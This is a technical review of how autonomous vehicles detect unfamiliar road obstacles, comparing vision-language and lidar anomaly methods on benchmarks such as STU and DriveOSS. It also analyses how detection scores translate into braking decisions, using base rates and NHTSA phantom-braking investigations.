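The five vulnerability ranks also leave out distinctions that a planner needs. When the researchers converted the Cityscapes classes, they gave poles, guard rails and vegetation the same rank, although hitting a bush is far less harmful than hitting a steel pole. A cat and a horse also share a rank. The prompt covers damage to the thing or person hit, but not danger to people in the car. The method does not depend on these two attributes, so others could be added, but engineers would have to choose them in advance and find training labels for them.

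The current version is likely to fail on a flooded lane. The drivability labels come from the lane map and the traffic lights, so they don't account for deep water. A simulated lane covered in puddles gets the same label as it would when dry.

The comparison also does not isolate the contribution of language. The other four networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while VOLA's model is much larger and was trained on a far wider range of images. A large model pretrained only on images, such as DINOv2, would make a fairer comparison and might close part of the gap.

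### Delay and invented descriptions

At 30 m/s, a car covers about 530 m in the 17.8 seconds that SAVANT needs with Gemini. The fine-tuned Qwen model cuts this to an acceptable 2.4 m but returns only a verdict. Most of the delay comes from running the model several times and generating text word by word. VOLA avoids this by running the model once and reading its internal vectors. But Zhang and colleagues report no running time for VOLA, and a model with four billion parameters is demanding for a car's computer. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines camera and lidar data to score anomalies without a language model and processes 21.8 frames per second.

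A VLM may also describe something that is not there. In SAVANT, an invented detail in one of the four descriptions becomes part of the evidence for the final judgement. Showing the model the image again probably helps. With untuned prompts, Gemini's accuracy was 77% when it judged from the descriptions alone and 85% when it also had the image. Some of that gain may have come from details the descriptions had left out, rather than from correcting false ones.

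When Brusnicki and colleagues used SAVANT to label images, they automatically discarded answers whose verdict contradicted the model's explanation. The need for this filter suggests that explanations do not always reliably describe how the model reached its verdict. The filter also cannot catch a false description that is consistent with the verdict. For example, the model could report a person behind a parked van when nobody is there, then label the scene "anomalous".

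Open-vocabulary detectors have a similar problem. Miller and colleagues prompted seven of them with only the names of objects absent from each photograph. Before any confidence threshold was applied, the detectors drew about 20 to 300 boxes per image. Most of these boxes had low scores, but so did many correct detections in the ordinary test. Raising the threshold until 95% of the remaining detections were correct discarded more than half of the correct ones. Prompting a detector with a long list of rare hazards could therefore cause frequent false alarms on roads where none of them is present.

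### What is still unknown to a model trained on the web

The four ordinary networks' driving labels don't include the horses in VOLA's test, but Qwen3.5 was almost certainly trained on many images of horses from the web. Similarly, the gap-checking method counts everything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes as unknown, although CLIP could name many of those things if given the words. Good results on such tests therefore show mainly that a VLM can apply what it learned in training to road scenes.

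Miller and colleagues propose defining "unknown" by the list of names given to the detector rather than by its training data. Under this definition, a horse is unknown to an open-vocabulary detector if no phrase on the list describes it, even if the model saw many horses in training. The definition suits detectors that match images to phrases, but not VOLA, which has no list of names. The relevant question for VOLA is whether what it learned from the web lets it correctly rank kinds of objects missing from the simulator.

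Web data may cover some rare events better than driving data do. People photograph floods and overturned lorries because they are unusual, and news captions describe them, whereas a fleet may drive for months without recording either. Planks and torn pieces of truck tyre are common hazards on motorways, but they are unremarkable, so people photograph and caption them less often. Web photographs also tend to show their subject large and near the centre, while a car has to recognise the same object far down the road from a few pixels.

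RoadAnomaly, one of the test sets that He and colleagues used, consists of 60 images from the internet. As with ImageNet-OOD, the training data of a model trained on web data may include some of these images with their captions. New recordings from a vehicle would be a stricter test.

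## What the benchmarks measure and show

Two lidar test sets, STU (2025) and DriveOSS (2026), consist of such recordings. Most published scores come from older camera test sets, which mix photographs from the web with photographs of objects that researchers put on the road. The sets differ in which objects count as unknown and which parts of the scene count towards the score, so the same percentage can mean different things on different sets.

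### What counts as unknown

| Test set | Unknown objects | Where they come from | Test size | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes | Objects placed on German streets | 275 images | Pixels |
| *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, anomaly track | Anything outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image | Web photographs | 100 images | Pixels and connected regions |
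| *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, obstacle track | Anything on the road | Objects placed on German and Swiss roads | 327 images | Pixels and connected regions on the road |
| OoDIS | As in the three sets above | As above | 787 images | Whole objects |
| STU | Possibly dangerous objects absent from the training data, mainly on the road | 68 staged sequences and 2 from ordinary driving | 8,022 lidar sweeps | Lidar points and whole objects within 50 m |
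| DriveOSS | Objects outside 19 known classes, on or right beside the drivable surface | Placed objects and chance finds | 3,759 lidar sweeps | Lidar points, with known and unknown classes together |

Fishyscapes uses images from Lost and Found, the stereo recordings that Pinggera and colleagues published in 2016. Lost and Found labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan and colleagues removed the images with these labels to make LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,043 images. Fishyscapes also has a second set, made by pasting objects from unrelated photo collections into Cityscapes scenes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) omits this set because many detectors train on images made in much the same way.

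The obstacle track's definition includes known objects, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. None of the obstacles is a parked car, so the track can't show whether a method detects obstacles in general or only unfamiliar ones. Scoring also excludes everything beside the road, so a novelty detector isn't penalized for flagging odd shopfronts.

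For most STU recordings, two people watched for traffic at either end of a quiet road while a third put an object on it, such as a bucket, chair or computer monitor. A driver then recorded the scene at up to 50 km/h. Nekrasov and colleagues checked the miscellaneous objects in existing driving datasets and picked test objects that did not match any of them. Objects that a model may have seen unlabeled in training, such as parking meters and lamps, are excluded from scoring.

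The four running cases fit these definitions unevenly. A mattress is the kind of object these benchmarks are designed to test. Horses appear in the anomaly track, but only in single still photographs. An overturned lorry belongs to a known class, and STU explicitly excludes collisions. The obstacle track counts patches of road that look different from the rest as drivable, so a detector would probably be penalised for flagging a flooded lane.

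### Camera results and outlier data

The table gives some results from the March 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues for the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. "Outlier data" means that the method was trained on stand-in anomalies, and region F1 is an average over several overlap requirements.

| Method | Outlier data | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | Region F1 | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | Region F1 |
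|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 22.6% | 59.3% |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4% | 0.10% | 43.3% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% |
| LR | Yes | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% | 72.6% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 0.30% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 10.3% |

The six methods with the highest AP on the obstacle track all used outlier data. Without such data, RbA reached an AP of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 3.3%. On Lost and Found, however, PixOOD had the highest AP of any method, and it used no outlier data. No method in the table is best on everything, and the choice between RbA and LR depends on whether pixels or regions matter more.

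LR's FPR95 of 100% is out of line with its other scores, but this can easily happen without a misprint. If a detector gives more than 5% of the obstacle pixels its lowest possible score, the only threshold that catches 95% of them flags the entire image. Missing a few objects completely is enough to cause this.

Comparing different methods does not isolate the effect of outlier data, because the methods also differ in their networks and stand-ins. Shoeb and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, using the same DINOv2 encoder and the same anomaly score, entropy, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread. Training with objects from COCO raised AP from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on Lost and Found, where it also cut FPR95 from 14.9% to 1.2%. This is strong evidence that stand-ins help on such tests.

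On the anomaly track, the best method that Chan and colleagues tested in 2021 had an AP of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 15.0%. Mu and colleagues' 2026 network, which also learned from stand-ins, had an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%.

Good results on one dataset have not always carried over to another. In the 2021 tests, a method that estimates the density of learned features had an AP of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 0.8% on the obstacle track. Lost and Found shares its camera setup and surroundings with Cityscapes, whereas the obstacle track includes snow, night scenes and unfamiliar road surfaces. The method apparently flagged the new surfaces as anomalies.

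The region scores are also somewhat generous because they rely on information that a developer lacks about objects its cars have not yet encountered. By default, Chan and colleagues set each method's threshold where it gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test images, which requires the correct labels. On the obstacle track, they then discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, a limit based on the smallest true obstacles.

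### Scoring whole objects

A planner needs to know where each object is, which a high pixel score does not guarantee. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabels the images of Fishyscapes and both *SegmentMeIfYouCan* tracks so that each object has its own outline. Two cows standing together count as two objects, and the labels include objects as small as ten pixels. The benchmark computes AP over objects and averages it across overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

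| Method | Outlier data | Extra segmentation model | Object AP | Object AP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | Yes | Yes | 25.2% | 42.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | No | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| U3HS | No | No | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 93.2% on the obstacle track, but its object AP on the obstacle images in OoDIS is 17.2%, or 28.4% with the lenient overlap requirement. Part of the drop probably comes from harder images. OoDIS has 85 more obstacle images than the main track, which is exactly the number of night and extreme-weather images that Chan and colleagues had kept separate. The rest is to be expected, because object AP gives a distant box the same weight as a nearby one that covers a hundred times as many pixels.

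These results are from 2024. Much of UGainS's lead comes from a general model that outlines objects, and such models have improved since, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

### Lidar results on STU

When STU appeared in 2025, methods adapted from camera images did very badly on it. The best of them, which compares three separately trained networks, had an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58% on the hidden test set. Later methods have done far better. The table shows results on the validation set because more are available for it. Panoptic quality (PQ) combines how many objects a method finds, how many it reports that aren't there, and how well it outlines the ones it finds. An object counts as found if the predicted and true points overlap by more than 50%.

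| Method | Synthetic anomalies in training | AP | FPR95 | PQ | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks compared | No | 6.9% | 37.3% | 7.3% | 17.7% |
| LIDO | No | 27.5% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 31.9% |
| NDP | Yes | 74.2% | 1.4% | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| COVAL | Yes | 89.0% | 0.13% | 58.0% | 67.9% |
| RGDB | Yes | 90.0% | 0.08% | 60.5% | 65.7% |

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which models the features of the known classes. *Counterfactual Occlusion-Aware Learning via Visibility Intervention for LiDAR Anomaly Detection* introduces COVAL. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGDB, the newest entry.

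In 1,960 sweeps, RGDB found 1,531 objects, missed about 800 and reported 331 that were not there. A method can therefore have an AP of 90% and still miss a third of the objects, at least by the 50% overlap rule. COVAL found slightly more objects than RGDB but had a lower PQ.

Synthetic anomalies are probably the main reason for the jump, but the kind matters a great deal. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced NDP, creates them by raising patches of road into irregular bumps. It also tests bins, lamps and parking meters left unlabelled in the training data as examples of unknown objects. AP was 2.1% with these roadside objects alone, 11.0% when they were combined with the bumps and treated as equally reliable, and 67.1% with the bumps alone. Combining the bumps with the roadside objects under a softened label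 gave the full 74.2%. A detector that learns "unknown" from a few repetitive roadside objects seems to learn to detect little beyond those objects.

Adding cameras can also improve lidar detection. The ReinSeg paper, by Zhang and colleagues, uses images to adjust LIDO's lidar features by at most 10% of each feature's size. AP rose from 27.5% to 35.7%, and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. The combined system still did better than lidar alone when camera images were missing or misaligned.

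The validation figures probably overstate how well the methods perform. NDP's AP fell from 74.2% on the validation set to 61.3% on the hidden test set, and its PQ fell from 38.6% to 25.0%. RGDB's result is for the validation set only, and a similar drop would put it well below 90%.

### DriveOSS

*DriveOSS* adds bad weather and darkness. Its 12,661 lidar frames come from 52 scenes, with synchronised images from six cameras. The "normal" frames contain no unknown objects and are used for training and for checking known classes.

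| Conditions | Normal frames | Frames for tuning | Test frames | Anomalous points in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,510 | 2,315 | 1,766 | 885,729 |
| Night | 263 | 287 | 357 | 42,979 |
| Cloudy | 822 | 742 | 666 | 71,440 |
| Rain | 564 | 696 | 618 | 66,509 |
| Snow | 465 | 238 | 352 | 89,803 |

Clear-weather frames make up under half of the test set but contain 77% of the anomalous points. Scores pooled over all conditions therefore mostly show whether a method detects objects in clear weather.

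LIDO had the best AUROC, 91.7%, and the lowest FPR95, 32.7%. The other methods apply a ready-made anomaly score to the output of an ordinary segmentation network. None of these scores was best for every network. The table shows the AUROC for the three networks that use only lidar.

| Anomaly score | P3Former | LCPS | Mask4Former-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 26.4% | 78.8% | **79.4%** |
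| Maximum logit | 34.6% | 46.1% | 76.4% |
| Energy | 37.9% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| Entropy | 26.6% | **79.8%** | 78.4% |
| RbA | **89.8%** | 50.7% | 67.9% |

RbA is excellent with P3Former but close to chance with LCPS. An AUROC of 26% means that P3Former was usually more confident about unknown objects than about known ones. A developer who chose a scoring method based on a paper that used a different network could easily end up with a detector that ranks known points as more likely to be unknown than the unknown points themselves.

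Adding a camera did not reliably improve anomaly detection. In Mask4Former-3D, it raised overlap on known classes by 13.5 percentage points in normal scenes, but AUROC fell for all five anomaly scores. ReinSeg's limit on how far images can change the lidar features may prevent this drop, but the two models' results come from different datasets, so they cannot confirm it.

The benchmark also tests detection and classification together. For each method, the researchers chose the score threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous points in the tuning frames, then relabelled every test point above it as unknown. LIDO again had the best overlap (IoU) for the unknown class, at 1.07%. Its average IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because so many ordinary points were relabelled as unknown.

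### How a high AUROC can go with so many false flags

AUROC compares one anomalous point with one normal point, but a real sweep has hundreds of normal points for every anomalous one. Some DriveOSS methods flagged almost every point and had an overlap of about 0.3% for the unknown class. A method that flags every point has an overlap equal to the share of points that are anomalous, so about 0.3% of the points must be anomalous.

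An AUROC of 91.7% means that a randomly chosen normal point outranks a randomly chosen anomalous one 8.3% of the time. In a sweep of 100,000 points, 300 of them anomalous, the average anomalous point would therefore have $0.083\times 99{,}700\approx 8{,}300$ normal points ranked above it.

At the threshold for 95% recall, LIDO flags 285 of the 300 anomalous points. With an FPR95 of 32.66%, it also flags about 32,560 normal ones. The overlap is

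$$\text{IoU}=\frac{285}{300+32{,}560}\approx 0.9\%$$

This is close to the 1.07% in the benchmark, where the threshold came from other frames. To reach 50% overlap at the same recall, the detector could flag at most 270 normal points, a false positive rate of 0.27%.

Anomalies are even rarer in STU. According to Zhang and colleagues, its validation set has 87,499 anomalous points among 193,879,969, or about 45 per sweep. The next table shows the same calculation for both datasets.

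| Dataset and method | AUROC | Anomalous points flagged per sweep | Normal points flagged per sweep | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveOSS, LIDO | 91.7% | 285 | 32,560 | 0.9% |
| STU, LIDO | 95.1% | 42 | 34,460 | 0.1% |
| STU, NDP | 99.5% | 42 | 1,410 | 2.9% |
| STU, RGDB | 99.9% | 42 | 80 | 35% |

The last two methods differ by less than half a percentage point in AUROC, but one raises about eighteen times as many false flags as the other. For lidar points, AUROC is almost no help in judging whether a detector is usable.

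A recall of 95% is a strict requirement, but accepting less would not help LIDO enough on DriveOSS. Its AP there is 4.4%, and since precision normally falls as recall rises, its precision at 50% recall can hardly be above 9%. Mask4Former-3D with RbA had the highest AP on DriveOSS, 12.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. By the same reasoning, its precision at 50% recall is at most about 25%.

Training on synthetic anomalies made a large difference on STU, but none of the methods in the DriveOSS comparison used it. The 1% overlap therefore fairly reflects the performance of ready-made scores and LIDO, but not of the best methods from late 2026. NDP, COVAL and RGDB might do much better on DriveOSS, or they might turn out to be fitted too closely to STU.

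### What the test objects have in common

People chose nearly all the objects in these tests, mostly things they could carry onto a road and remove quickly. Most STU objects are less than a metre high. DriveOSS lists boxes, furniture, tools, bags, carts and boards, but no animals. The staged objects also stand still. A score on either dataset is therefore evidence about small, stationary things on or beside the road, not about large, moving animals such as a loose horse.

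The synthetic anomalies are of the same kind. NDP learns from bumps in the road, and RGDB adds boxes, cylinders and other solid shapes standing on the ground. These choices are sensible, but they match the test objects so closely that the detectors may have learned to find anything that sticks up from the road, as a class-free obstacle detector does. It is unclear whether they would flag a lorry on its side.

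The mix of objects also depends on what the researchers had available, not on how often cars meet each kind, so a developer can't infer from a recall of 66% on STU what share of real road hazards would be detected. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help either, because it requires unexpected objects to be encountered by chance.

STU's validation set has fewer independent examples than its 1,960 sweeps. The sweeps come from 19 sequences with at most nine unknown objects each, so they show at most 171 different objects, many of them repeatedly. RGDB's lead of one percentage point over COVAL could be due to a few objects.

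Developers also have to fix a threshold before an unfamiliar object turns up, but DriveOSS sets its threshold using unknown objects from the same recording campaign, and FPR95 uses the test objects themselves. If a new object scores lower than the ones used for tuning, recall will be worse than planned, and no benchmark figure shows this in advance.

Most of these tests also score each frame separately. A car captures many frames of an object as it approaches, and it can miss the object in the first few if it detects it in time to stop. The benchmarks do not report the distance at first detection, which probably matters most to a motorway driver. STU's labels extend to 150 m, but it scores objects only up to 50 m away, less than the 75 m braking distance of a car at motorway speed. Using earlier frames can improve detection considerably. When Jiang and colleagues added up to four preceding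 sweeps to one part of RGDB, its AP rose from 76.1% to 83.6%.

False alarms on ordinary roads also get little attention, because the test sequences are meant to show anomalies. Jiang and colleagues checked 287 sweeps that contained no anomalies. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of normal points overall, the better of RGDB's two parts flagged about 77 points per sweep. That is more than the 45 anomalous points in an average STU sweep, although scattered points are easier to discard than a compact cluster. No result here gives the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

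### Generic detectors against models of the named object

These benchmarks are not designed to measure how much better a detector with a "horse" class works on horses than a generic detector does. A developer would want to know this before adding the class. STU and DriveOSS keep the test objects out of the training data because an object that a model has learned by name no longer counts as unknown. The comparisons above therefore include no detector trained on the test objects as named classes.

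The closest evidence comes from *OoDIS*, which mentions that in follow-up work on its images, open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO clearly outperformed VOS, a conventional detector of unknown objects, but still left much room for improvement. This favours detecting objects by name, but Grounding DINO also learned from a far larger and more varied set of images, which may explain its advantage instead.

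Bevandić's experiment with people as the unknown class came closer to a fair test, but it lacks the AP on the same images for an identical network trained on the class "person".

Any driving dataset with labelled animals would allow the full comparison. Researchers could train one network with a horse class, then train a second on the same data with every horse removed and add a generic detector to it. They could test both on the same horses at the same false-alarm rate. Testing both on cows would show how much the horse class helps with an animal that is in neither network's class list.

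## Turning an "unknown" flag into a driving decision

Benchmark scores measure only detection, but the car then has to brake, steer or carry on. Its options depend on how the perception system represents the object for the planner.

### What the planner can do with each description

| What perception sends | What the planner can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Class name and box ("horse") | Look up likely motion, harm on contact and traffic rules | Little, if the name is right |
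| "Unknown" flag with a position | Keep clear of the place and track the object | Expected motion, harm on contact, right of way |
| Occupied cell | Keep the path out of the cell, however odd the object's shape | The same, and where one object ends and the next begins |
| Attributes, such as hardness | Weigh contact against braking | Anything not on the list of attributes |

VOLA's ranks for drivability and vulnerability are attributes in this sense.

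An "unknown" flag and a position are almost enough for planning around a mattress lying still, but not around a horse, because they don't show how the object is likely to move or how serious a collision would be. They also don't show who has right of way. A car must let a person cross at a zebra crossing, but if perception reports someone waiting there in a bulky costume only as "unknown, stationary, beside the road", the planner has no basis for stopping.

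A wrong label can be worse than an "unknown" flag, because the planner applies the wrong expectations without extra caution. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that motion prediction typically uses only the most likely class, which causes errors when, for example, a bicycle looks like a motorcycle. Suppose a detector gives a rider waiting at a junction a 55% chance of being on a bicycle and a 45% chance of being on a motorcycle. In three seconds, a bicycle accelerating at 1 m/s² covers 4.5 m, while a motorcycle accelerating at 4 m/s² covers 18 m. A predictor that keeps only "bicycle" will be badly wrong in nearly half of such cases. Passing both probabilities to the predictor would help, but the survey describes this as an open problem.

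### Tracking and predicting something without a name

A tracker can estimate an object's velocity without knowing its class. The simplest prediction is that the object will keep this velocity, which works for a box sliding along a motorway but not for a standing horse that suddenly runs.

The planner could allow for sudden movement instead. An object that can accelerate at up to $a$ may be anywhere within $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ of its predicted position after time $t$. With $a=5$ m/s² and $t=2$ s, that is 10 m in every direction. Motorway lanes are less than 4 m wide, so a planner that allowed this much for every unknown object would treat a mattress as blocking the whole carriageway. A class name lets the planner use a large $a$ for the horse and a value near zero for the mattress.

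Unknown objects are also harder to track. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025), a review of tracking methods, lists dependence on the initial detection and trouble with hidden objects among the remaining gaps. Class-free clusters add another difficulty because their visible extent changes as the car approaches. If the visible part of an overturned lorry grows from 4 m to 8 m in half a second, the centre of the cluster shifts by 2 m, and a simple tracker would estimate a speed of 4 m/s for a stationary lorry.

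Some newer methods don't divide the scene into separate objects. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that divide an overhead lidar map into cells and predict the motion of each cell, whatever is in it. *TriO*, from the self-driving lorry developer Waabi, predicts future occupied space and obstacle outlines. In an example from the company, the model predicts that a cyclist may either ride straight on or turn. Such a forecast can represent several possible futures without naming an object's class, but the network still has to learn from examples how things move.

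Forecasts can also fail without any warning from the detector. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Guo and Su point out that planners act on predicted futures, so a novelty check on single frames can miss a bad forecast. They instead monitor forecasting errors with a method based on the cumulative sum (CUSUM). In a simple version, each error above a set allowance adds the excess to a running total, and each error below it reduces the total, which cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.8 m and an alarm at 3 m, a single error of 2 m adds only 1.2 m, but three in a row raise the alarm. Their version also distinguishes periods of low and high error and adapts the threshold to each.

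A follow-up by the same researchers, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), adds mathematical guarantees on detection delay and false alarms. According to the paper, wrong forecasts often still look plausible and may not raise the model's reported uncertainty. This kind of monitor can measure an error only after the object has moved, which may be too late if a horse bolts a few metres ahead of the car.

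### When braking is worth it

Suppose perception reports an obstacle in the car's path, and $p$ is the probability that it is real. Let $C_h$ be the cost of hitting it and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. If braking prevents the collision, carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_h$ and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_b$. The car should therefore brake when

$$p\,C_h>(1-p)\,C_b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_h}$$

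The threshold depends on the traffic as well as the object. The penalties below are invented, with needless braking on an empty road set to 1.

| Possible obstacle | Traffic behind | Cost of a hit | Cost of needless braking | Brake if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | None | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Mattress | None | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Mattress | Lorry close behind | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Plastic bag | Lorry close behind | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

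An "unknown" flag forces the planner to use an average cost. Suppose that nine in ten flagged objects are bags, with a cost of 0.1, and one in ten is a concrete block, with a cost of 100. The average cost is about 10, which gives a threshold of 9% on an empty road. If the planner knew what the object was, the threshold would be 91% for a bag and 1% for a block, so using the average makes it brake too readily for bags and not readily enough for blocks.

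*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) adds a novelty detector to emergency braking and weights errors similarly. It gives a missed hazard a severity of 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1, because a following vehicle may hit the car. These values imply braking when $p$ exceeds $25\%$. In the paper's simulated town, the car braked if either the object detector or the novelty detector responded. Total risk, the sum of each error's probability times its severity, fell from 0.63 to 0.21, and most of the remaining risk came from needless braking.

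Their data covered ten levels of rain equally, and eight of those levels counted as unfamiliar. Unfamiliar conditions are much rarer on real roads, so the novelty detector would have fewer chances to help there. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the calculated risk is valid only if the test data match the conditions the car will meet.

The formula also treats braking as all or nothing. If the car detects a possible mattress from far enough away, it can act on weaker evidence by easing off and looking again. If easing off needlessly counts as 0.1 in the formula, compared with 1 for braking needlessly, it is worth doing at any probability above about 0.5%, provided that it leaves enough room to avoid a real mattress.

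### Why most alarms can be false

The anomaly score does not give $p$ directly, because $p$ also depends on how rare obstacles are. Suppose a car meets one real unknown obstacle per 10,000 km, its detector has 95% recall, and it raises one false alarm per 100 km. Over 10,000 km, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+100}\approx 0.94\%$$

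An alarm with this probability justifies braking for a possible person but not for a possible mattress, given the invented penalties above. A robotaxi that drives 300 km a day and brakes at every alarm would brake needlessly about three times a day.

To reach the 25% threshold in Yuhas and Easwaran's model, the detector could raise at most 2.85 false alarms per 10,000 km, or one every 3,500 km. For the mattress on an empty road, where hitting it is 20 times as bad as braking needlessly, the detector could raise up to 19 per 10,000 km, or about one every 530 km.

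The planner can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. Over 10,000 km, it passes on 0.855 real alarms and two false ones, so about 30% of the remaining alarms are real, but overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. The gain also depends on what causes the false alarms. Another frame from the same camera does little to rule out a shadow, which will probably still look like an obstacle.

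### Ignoring what is off the car's path

Many alarms are for things the car will never reach. One remedy is to suppress anomalies away from the road, as *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does. Its method, SOTA, multiplies the pixel scores from an existing anomaly detector, such as RbA, by a road mask that is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. It passes both the filtered and the original scores to SAM, a general segmentation model, which outlines the objects.

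The original scores matter because an obstacle on the road can leave a hole in the road mask, and multiplication alone would erase the obstacle along with the false alarms. The paper describes filling such holes by shrinking and then regrowing the mask, but that order normally removes small specks and leaves holes open. The original scores therefore probably protect the obstacle better.

On the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, FPR95 fell from 5.8% to 1.9%. A breakdown on two other test sets shows that the road mask accounts for only a small part of the improvement there:

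| Version | FPR95 on RoadAnomaly | FPR95 on Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| RbA alone | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| With fine-tuned SAM, original scores only | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| With road-filtered scores as well | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Full method, which also adds the scores to SAM's image features | 4.0% | 3.5% |

The full method took 0.37 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, twice as long as RbA alone. A car at 30 m/s travels 11 m in that time.

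A road mask does not account for where the car is going. In *Detecting What Matters* (2025), Taha, Ahmed and colleagues instead trained a detector to label every object as harmful or harmless based on whether it lies in a "danger zone" ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its length is twice the speed in metres per second plus a minimum safe distance. The detector receives the speed and steering angle along with the camera and lidar data.

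The detector was tested in simulation on 11 kinds of object that were absent from the training data, such as mailboxes and hay bales. When only mislabelled objects counted as errors, average precision for harmful objects was 74% on familiar kinds and 71% on unfamiliar ones. The figure for unfamiliar kinds fell to 65% when boxes drawn where there was no object also counted. The detector can therefore judge position fairly well for objects it was not trained to recognise.

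But the "harmful" label doesn't depend on what the object is. A paper bag and a concrete block in the same place get the same label, and a horse beside the road is labeled harmless until it steps into the zone. The zone's length also grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s, the zone is 60 m long plus the minimum distance, but a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. Taha and colleagues present the rule as a first step and plan to develop better ones.

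### What needless braking costs

Evidence about needless braking comes mainly from vehicle safety investigations. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarised four of them in *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) on Cruise's robotaxis, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) on Daimler's lorries, and *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) on Tesla's cars. Consumer Reports describes a similar recall by Hyundai.

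| Vehicles | Number investigated | Reports or events | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 crashes with injury |
| Zoox vehicles | 258 | Not stated | 4 | 3 crashes with injury |
| Daimler lorries | About 250,000 | 347 reports | 24 | 13 reports of injury, 1 of a death |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 reports | 0 | 0 |
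| Hyundai cars and pickups | Not stated | 376 reports | 4 | 4 people |

The rows are not directly comparable. The Cruise count includes every hard braking event, appropriate or not, while the counts for Daimler, Tesla and Hyundai come from reports, and drivers are probably more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. The causes also vary. Cruise's recall mentions wrong predictions about vehicles following closely behind, which are unrelated to unknown objects. The figures therefore illustrate the possible effects of needless braking but can't be used to estimate how often generic detectors cause it.

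In the Tesla incidents, the cars typically slowed by 10–20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions, but drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The record is therefore less reassuring for robotaxis, which have no driver to do this.

The Cruise figures allow a rough estimate of the braking threshold. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. If hitting an obstacle did as much harm as the average crash from hard braking, and crashes were the only harm counted, braking would be worthwhile above $p=0.13\%$. In the base-rate example, 0.94% of the alarms were real, well above that threshold, so braking would be justified. But if only a tenth of the events were needless and those caused all ten crashes, the threshold would be 1.3%, and the same alarms would not justify braking. NHTSA's summary does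 not include the number of needless events, so it is unclear which threshold is closer to the truth.

### Known classes first, with a generic fallback

Developers can combine specific models and generic detectors in layers. Aurora's system matches known objects first, then a layer called the Remainder Explainer handles the leftover sensor data. According to the company's 2026 description, this layer also gives each obstacle a learned "avoidance score" based on its size, estimated material and motion.

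The score provides some of the information that an "unknown" flag lacks. In one example, the system identifies a tumbleweed as soft, so the lorry can drive over it if there is no room to change lane. In another, a charred trailer partly blocked the lane outside El Paso. The system had not encountered such an object in training, but it gave the trailer a high avoidance score and the lorry drove around it. Aurora does not report how often the score is wrong. As with VOLA's ranks, engineers also had to choose the properties in advance.

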